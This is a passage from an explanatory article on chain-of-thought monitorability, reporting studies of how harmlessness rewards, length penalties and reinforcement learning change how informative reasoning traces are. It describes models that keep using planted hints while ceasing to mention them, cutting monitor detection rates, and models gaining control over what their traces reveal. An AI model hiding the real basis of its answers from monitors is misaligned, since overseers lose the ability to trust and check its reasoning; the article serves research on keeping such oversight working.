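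Judging only the summary still affects the trace, because GRPO also reinforces the reasoning that came before a helpful summary. But a well-written trace can't raise the helpfulness score by itself, and discussing a doubt or a bad idea in the trace doesn't lower it.

The harmlessness reward, by contrast, puts direct pressure on the trace, as Google's run did. A trace that considers a dangerous request and decides to refuse could score lower than one that refuses without discussing it. DeepSeek had a reason to accept this, since users can read R1's traces, and harmful instructions are just as harmful there as in the summary. OpenAI avoided the conflict by hiding o1's traces. Researchers could test whether this training made R1's traces less informative by comparing how often harmful answers follow innocent-looking traces before and after it.

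### Do length penalties carry the same risk?

A length penalty applies to a model's admission of a shortcut as it does to any other text, and the admission rarely makes the answer more accurate. If the model can take the shortcut without explaining it, the shorter trace gets a higher reward.

NeuronFeed reports on an experiment that tested this by planting misleading hints in questions given to two Qwen3 models. After training with a length penalty, the traces mentioned the hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, although the hints influenced the answers nearly as much as before. For the shortest traces, a monitor's detection rate fell from 69% to 49% for the 14-billion-weight model and from 60% to 48% for the 4-billion-weight one. The trained models' traces also did worse than original traces cut to the same length by deleting random sentences, so the penalty seems to have removed mentions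 of the hints disproportionately.

The result depends on what counts as disclosure. A trace might include a professor's suggestion of answer A, followed by a claim of solving the problem independently and the choice of A. This mentions the hint without acknowledging any reliance on it. Under a stricter definition, where the hint must appear in the trace as a reason for the answer, disclosure has risen with length penalties in some small models, so the direction of the effect is not settled.

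Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that compression made the traces of GPT-OSS-120B harder to monitor. The penalty, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* adapts from earlier work, applies only when every response in the group is correct:

reward = 1 − clip((length − median) / (longest − median), 0, 1)

Correct responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens have a median length of 2,500, so their rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. This design protects correct answers to hard questions better than a fixed penalty per token, because one wrong answer in the group removes the penalty. But the trace evidently still lost information.

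Bakker and Anwar repaired some of the damage with further training. They rewarded the model for mutual information between its trace and its output, which is higher when reading the trace makes the output easier to predict. This requires no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The training improved monitoring of the compressed model and of models that other kinds of training had made harder to monitor. A possible weakness is that a trace can predict an answer without revealing the reason for it. For example, "So the answer is B" makes the output easy to predict but doesn't reveal whether the model used a hint.

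Measuring only accuracy and length misses other side effects. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of compressing reasoning and found that they often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination, or less reliable across languages. These effects differed between methods, so a good result for one method doesn't show that the others avoid these problems.

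### Reinforcement learning without a penalty on the text

Reinforcement learning can change how informative a reasoning trace is, even when no reward is based on the trace. Earlier studies had reported that traces become more informative early in training that rewards correct answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this gain depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. Better reasoning performance didn't by itself make the traces more transparent.

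In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what their traces say when instructed to. This is reassuring because a model that can't control its trace would find it hard to hide anything there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, with stronger control than any other current model.

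By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control, while better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models improve. Developers have also used model-generated traces to teach many models to backtrack and verify, so the method that spreads these behaviors may also make the text less reliable evidence of them.
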